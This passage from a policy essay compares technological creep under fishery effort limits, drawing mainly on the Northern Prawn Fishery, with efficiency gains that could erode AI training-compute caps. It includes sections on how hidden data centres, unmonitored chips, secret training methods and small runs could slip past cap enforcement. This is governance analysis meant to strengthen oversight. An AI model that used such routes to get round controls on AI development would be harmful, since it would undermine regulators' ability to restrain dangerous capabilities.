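Counting on this would be risky. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for large models are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. They also leave out better data and post-training, which may account for most of the recent gains. The Epoch AI essay notes that capabilities kept improving in a recent year in which training compute grew little. Officials should start with a high rate and lower it if measurements under the cap show slower gains, since they can raise a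 cap again but can't easily withdraw a dangerous model that people have already copied.

### When the cap reaches ordinary hardware

A cap that falls by two thirds or nine tenths every year soon reaches computers that nobody would think of regulating today. MIRI's draft lets anyone own as many as 16 H100s, or chips of equal total speed, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If they run at 40% of their rated speed, a reasonable figure for training, they perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

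| Years after the start | Cap at threefold | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Cap at tenfold | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 10^23 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 10^22 | 18 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks | 10^21 | 2 days |

At first, a small company or university group would need years to break the cap with the 16 chips it may keep unmonitored. After two years at the tenfold rate, it would need less than three weeks. The cap would also have fallen to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no approval. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink along with the cap, and the draft allows officials to change it.

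A falling cap would next reach home computers. A top gaming graphics card has roughly a fifth of an H100's speed for this kind of work, so in a year it could perform about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A cap that starts at 10^24 would fall to that level in about five and a half years at the threefold rate and a little over two and a half at the tenfold rate. According to Epoch AI's figures, AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. If gaming cards improve as quickly, the cap would reach them sooner, after about four years at the threefold rate or just over two at the tenfold rate.

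Under Aguirre's higher cap of 10^27 FLOP, it would take longer to reach the same graphics card, almost 12 years at the threefold rate or between five and six at the tenfold rate if hardware stood still. But developers could train far more capable models in the meantime.

Enforcement would become difficult well before then. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or an office building, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

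A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so it is little threat to Aguirre's cap at first. If the cap fell tenfold a year, the same site could break it in a month after two years. Even before any cuts, a site with only 100 chips could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about ten months. The draft therefore depends on finding existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to work even as the cap falls. However, they estimate that about a million existing chips may have no known owner, and those could already be in hidden sites.

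*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring has to cover more and more compute as efficiency improves, or cover a great deal from the start. MIRI's drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their treaty would slow the efficiency gains. It would prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable and restrict training runs above 10^22 FLOP to methods from an approved list. Fishery law has few parallels apart from the Dutch rules that stopped herring boats from innovating for three centuries.

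A list of approved methods could also make the correction more accurate. Officials could test how much compute a proposed method saves at the scale of the cap, and lower the cap by that amount before allowing its use. AFMA did something similar when it set a shorter headrope for boats with four nets. The draft's definition of methods includes ways of selecting and generating data, so better data would count too. But developers could still try out unlisted methods in runs below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody would inspect their code, and those runs could achieve more as the methods became more efficient.

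## Judging how far the fisheries precedent carries over

The fisheries record suggests a pessimistic argument about compute caps:

1. Limits on fishing inputs lost force as catchability rose.
2. This happened because owners profit from getting more out of each permitted unit.
3. AI developers under a compute cap would have the same incentive, and the means to act on it.
4. A compute cap that nobody corrects would therefore lose force too.
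5. Fishery managers often corrected their limits too late or by too little, so AI regulators probably would as well.

No published work appears to compare fishing limits with compute caps. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to a comparison with uranium. Uranium is a good precedent for tracking a material that comes from a few suppliers, but it is less useful for understanding creep, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by about two thirds every year and the uranium needed for a weapon does not.

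### Whether the well-studied fisheries are typical

Most of the evidence on creep corrections comes from fisheries with unusually good records. Scherrer and Galbraith note that scientists assess the stocks behind only about half of the world's reported catch, and that the remaining stocks are probably in much worse condition. Where nobody assesses the stock, probably nobody measures creep either. The managers of the fisheries with good records therefore struggled with creep even though they were probably better informed than most.

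Some fisheries don't fit the pattern. Pacific tuna boats have shown little creep since their owners began paying by the day to fish. Scherrer and Galbraith find that since the late 1980s, fishing mortality in Alaska has stayed near 30% of the level that would give the largest sustainable catch, although the boats' equipment has undoubtedly improved. But Alaska relies mainly on strict catch quotas, so its success is little evidence that a limit on boats or days can hold.

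### The Northern Prawn Fishery today

Tiger prawns in the Northern Prawn Fishery are mostly not in poor condition after almost 50 years of effort limits, which suggests that creep has not defeated those limits. In the latest assessment, both species of tiger prawn and both species of endeavour prawn were above the limit that managers use to identify a depleted stock, according to AFMA's *Final NPRAG May 2026 minutes* (2026), a record of a meeting of its scientific and industry advisers. Fishing power has also been fairly stable since 2019.

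Brown tiger prawns are the case where it is unclear whether creep did lasting damage. The fleet caught 106 tonnes in 2025, the least on record and about 45% less than the year before. Boats spent fewer days fishing for them (339 instead of 468), but the catch per day also fell by about a quarter. The advisers think a climate shift made the stock less productive from around 2000. ABARES, the Australian government's agricultural and fisheries research agency, raised the possibility that overfishing in the late 1990s was responsible. If it was, creep may have contributed, because boats improved during those years while the number of hull and engine units stayed the same.

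The advisers cited research that found fishing alone could not explain why the stock failed to recover over the next two decades, so they adopted a model that predicts a weaker recovery. If they are wrong, managers may stop trying to rebuild a stock that fishing depleted.

The fishery's profits are in worse condition than its prawn stocks. ABARES's *Australian fisheries economic indicators* tracks net economic returns, or what remains after all costs, including a normal return on the owners' capital. These rose from a loss of 20.8 million Australian dollars in 2004–05 to a gain of 38.0 million in 2015–16, helped at first by a smaller fleet, but had fallen to 4.4 million by 2021–22. ABARES attributes at least part of the fall to higher costs and generally lower prawn prices, since productivity showed no trend over those years.

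More recent figures are also poor. According to AFMA's *Oct 2025 NORMAC Minutes* (2025), just under 40% of 41 surveyed boats were profitable in 2023. AFMA's *NPRAG November25 Minutes* (2026) reports that returns were about $30 million lower in 2025 than in 2017, even though the fleet caught more tiger prawns in 2025. A Raptis and Sons, which has 17 vessels, is closing. Baird Maritime's *Australian prawn fishing business A Raptis and Sons to cease operations* reports that the company's administrators blamed rising costs, smaller catches and an oversupply in the 2022–23 season.

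AFMA has since cut the fishery's gear by 31%, after a long debate about whether fewer boats would make the fishery more profitable. The limit on fishing days currently has little effect. The assessment recommended 4,546 boat-days for the 2026 tiger prawn season. If 36 boats fish, each could fish for 126 days, but the season lasts only 122.

Creep weakened the limits in this fishery but did not make them ineffective, largely because managers kept changing the unit and removing boats. Tiger prawns got into trouble in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, when fishing power grew faster than managers cut effort. This history reasonably supports the claim that an uncorrected limit loses force, but it does not show that input limits are bound to fail.

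### Who finds the improvements

Owners profit from getting more out of each unit, but some technological creep, such as the spread of GPS, would have happened even without any limit. The argument about compute therefore requires only the weaker claim that efficiency will keep improving under a cap, whatever the reason.

The incentive to catch more also has limits. In early May 2026, one company's boats stopped fishing for banana prawns while plenty were left, because they had caught everything the company had promised to buyers. An AI developer is less likely to run out of uses for a more capable model.

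In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose using this incentive deliberately, through market-based rules that would reward AI developers for efficiency, to help smaller developers and reduce environmental harm. If the rules worked, developers would need less compute for the same performance. That would serve the proposal's aims, but it would also make a compute cap less effective at restraining capability.

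Scherrer and Galbraith point out that fishing technology generally comes from other fields, such as satellite positioning and robotics. A trawler's owner can buy sonar but is unlikely to invent a better kind. But the companies under a compute cap employ many of the people who would find ways to do more with the same compute, so the cap is more likely to lead to efficiency gains. Regulators could also restrict or monitor this research, as MIRI's draft treaty would, which fishery managers could rarely do.

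AI can also help with the research. This has no real counterpart in fishing, where a better sonar set doesn't help anyone design the next one. In Tadepalli's model, human researchers are scarce and effective compute is plentiful. As AI learns to do more kinds of research, more of the work moves from people to computers, so total research capacity grows even if the number of researchers and the amount of effective compute stay the same. A cap that held capability down would also hold back this process. But if capability rose despite the cap, the process might begin and make the cap lose its effect faster.

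### Less room for error

The most obvious difference is speed, since AI developers may gain as much efficiency in one year as a fishing fleet gains in several decades. But even at the same speed, creep would be harder to tolerate under a compute cap than in a fishery.

Harm to a fish stock depends on the fleet's total catch. If one skipper in a fleet of 52 equal boats becomes twice as effective, fishing pressure rises by only about 2%. A compute cap, by contrast, is meant to stop any developer from building a dangerous model, so it has to account for the best methods anyone has. If one company's methods are four times as efficient as the average, a cap that regulators set for the average is four times too loose for that company.

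Those methods may also be secret. An inspector can see a second net or a new engine, but a better training method may be a small change to a program. If a company keeps the method private, regulators will underestimate what the company can do. If the method leaks, competitors can copy it at almost no cost, whereas each trawler owner had to buy and install a GPS receiver.

Overfishing usually does its damage over several years, and a stock can often recover if managers notice in time. But a single AI model might cause great harm before the next review of the cap, and recalling it may be impossible once people have copied it.

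Fishing also slows down by itself as fish become scarce. A day at sea stops paying when the value of the catch falls to the cost of the day, which happens at a fish density of

D = c / (pq)

where c is the cost of a day's fishing, p is the price per tonne and q is catchability. Owners have little reason to keep fishing below that density. Creep weakens this natural brake, because a higher q makes it worthwhile to pursue scarcer fish. Ten years of creep at 3% lower the break-even density by about 26%. Still, the brake exists, and training an AI model has nothing equivalent. Each further improvement in performance does take a larger multiple of compute, but one developer's training run doesn't make the next one less productive.

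### Advantages for AI regulators

Compute is fairly easy to find, count and restrict. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) points out that a developer can also estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, and that officials can verify the amount afterwards. A skipper cannot predict a day's catch, but a regulator could use the developer's estimate to refuse permission for a run before it produces anything.

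This helps only with models that need a lot of compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. They warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. All proposed caps are far too high to stop such a small training run.

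Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, which should also help. But the Northern Prawn Fishery had few owners to supervise too, since it has only 52 licensed boats and Raptis alone owned a substantial fleet, and managers still needed more than 20 years to arrive at a unit based on nets.

A regulator that oversees only a few companies can also become dependent on them. The prawn fishery had to postpone its July 2026 survey of spawning prawns until 2027 because the Raptis boats it had planned to use were no longer available. That survey is one of the few measures of the stock that do not come from commercial catches. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers in a similar way for training records and access to models.

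### Whether AI corrections would also come late

The inference that corrections to AI caps will come late, as they did in fisheries, is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on why fishery managers were late.

One reason was that each cut took something valuable from people who had paid for it. Jarrett explains that Australian fishing rights under the 1991 law last at least ten years, carry over automatically when a management plan changes, and are accepted by banks as security for loans. A cap on the size of each training run would not create a right that companies could buy or mortgage. Companies would still lose money if the cap were lowered, because they have spent heavily on data centres for large runs, but they could use many of the same chips to serve customers.

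Another possible reason is that early managers did not expect creep. AI regulators have had plenty of warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for instance, cautioned that rules based on training compute may quickly become outdated. But warning alone is not enough. Queensland expected creep, wrote a correction into its law from the start, and still removed less effort than it had planned.

Even a punctual correction may not be sufficient. In Scherrer and Galbraith's model of the world's fisheries, governments adjust the legal target for effort every year to offset creep exactly. Fishers respond partly to that target and partly to profit:

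change in effort = e^(−S) × (pull of profit) + (1 − e^(−S)) × (pull of the legal target)

S is the strength of enforcement. Profit has a weight of about 5% when S is 3 and less than 0.01% when S is 10, the value that best matches the record in Alaska.

The profit from illegal fishing keeps growing as boats improve, so even a weight of 5% eventually has a large effect. With creep of 5% a year and S at 3, the world's fish fall below 3% of their natural abundance by 2100. If technology had stopped improving in 2020, the strength of enforcement would make little difference. With creep, enforcement has to keep getting stronger just to hold fishing at the same level, which Scherrer and Galbraith call a "Red Queen race". Nobody can measure S directly, so the dates matter less than the mechanism.

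The mechanism probably also applies to compute. As methods improve, an illegal training run of a given size produces a more capable model and becomes more tempting. A falling cap makes smaller runs illegal, and smaller runs are easier to hide. Corrections to a compute cap therefore also seem likely to be late or inadequate. These pressures and the speed of the gains are stronger reasons to expect this than the slowness of fishery managers.

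### A cap that only buys time

Someone could accept the whole argument and still want a compute cap. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, because researchers need time to learn how to make AI safe. A cap that is not adjusted for efficiency gains still stops the growth in compute.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how long this could delay a dangerous capability. Suppose governments cap training runs at the size of today's largest, training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, and the capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute.

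| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to reach the capability without a cap | Time with a fixed cap | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Tenfold | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 45-fold | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 6 months |

The cap weakens in every row but still delays the capability. Correcting for only part of the efficiency growth would delay it further. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and regulators correct for only threefold growth, developers need 5.7 years to reach the capability instead of 3.0. In a fishery, a correction that incomplete would count as a clear failure, but here it would almost double the time available.

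The table assumes that efficiency grows at the same rate with or without a cap. A cap might gain more time than the table shows if it also restricted experiments, or less if it pushed developers to look harder for ways to save computation.

Ending a cap could also force society to adapt to a sudden jump in AI capabilities instead of gradual progress. Carlsmith lists such "overhangs" among the ways that restraint can backfire. If companies kept adding chips at the old pace during a three-year cap, they could increase the compute in their largest runs by a factor of 125 as soon as it ended, and use it with three years of better methods. To avoid this, a government that wanted a temporary cap would need to limit the stock of chips as well, or raise the cap in stages.

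### A cap that people wrongly trust

A cap could also do harm if people wrongly believed it was working. Scherrer and Galbraith warn that better technology can create a "false sense of security" under weak regulation, because catches and profits stay high in their model until about 2050 and are easier to measure than fish stocks.

The equivalent for AI would be a register in which every training run is below the legal limit while the models become steadily more dangerous. Such a cap would be worse than none if it led governments to give up other protections. For example, they might exempt runs below the cap from safety testing. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, after two years a run just below the cap could produce a model that would have needed about 100 times the cap at the start, and nobody would be required to test it.

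A cap that becomes less effective over time could also undermine trust between rivals. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example of two countries deciding whether to race to build superintelligent AI. The risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. Holding back can be sensible as long as the other country does the same, but if it races, you have a strong reason to race too. An agreement therefore works only if each side can see that the other is holding back. If one side secretly finds much better training methods, it can obey a compute cap and still pull ahead. Once the other side suspects this, evidence that nobody has exceeded the cap will no longer reassure it.

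A cap might also change who reaches a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues expect the companies that spend most on compute to usually get there first, with smaller developers following as training becomes cheaper. That delay gives the leaders a chance to discover the danger and build defences. A cap on each training run would set the same maximum compute for every company that could afford it, so the leaders would keep only whatever advantage they had in methods. If the cap then became less effective, several companies might reach the same capability at about the same time.

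These dangers are more serious if nobody measures capability separately from compute. Western Australia's lobster managers surveyed their breeding stock, so they could track its condition without relying on the fleet's catch rates. Regular tests of models trained below the cap could provide a similar check, and the EU's AI Act already allows regulators to act on the results.
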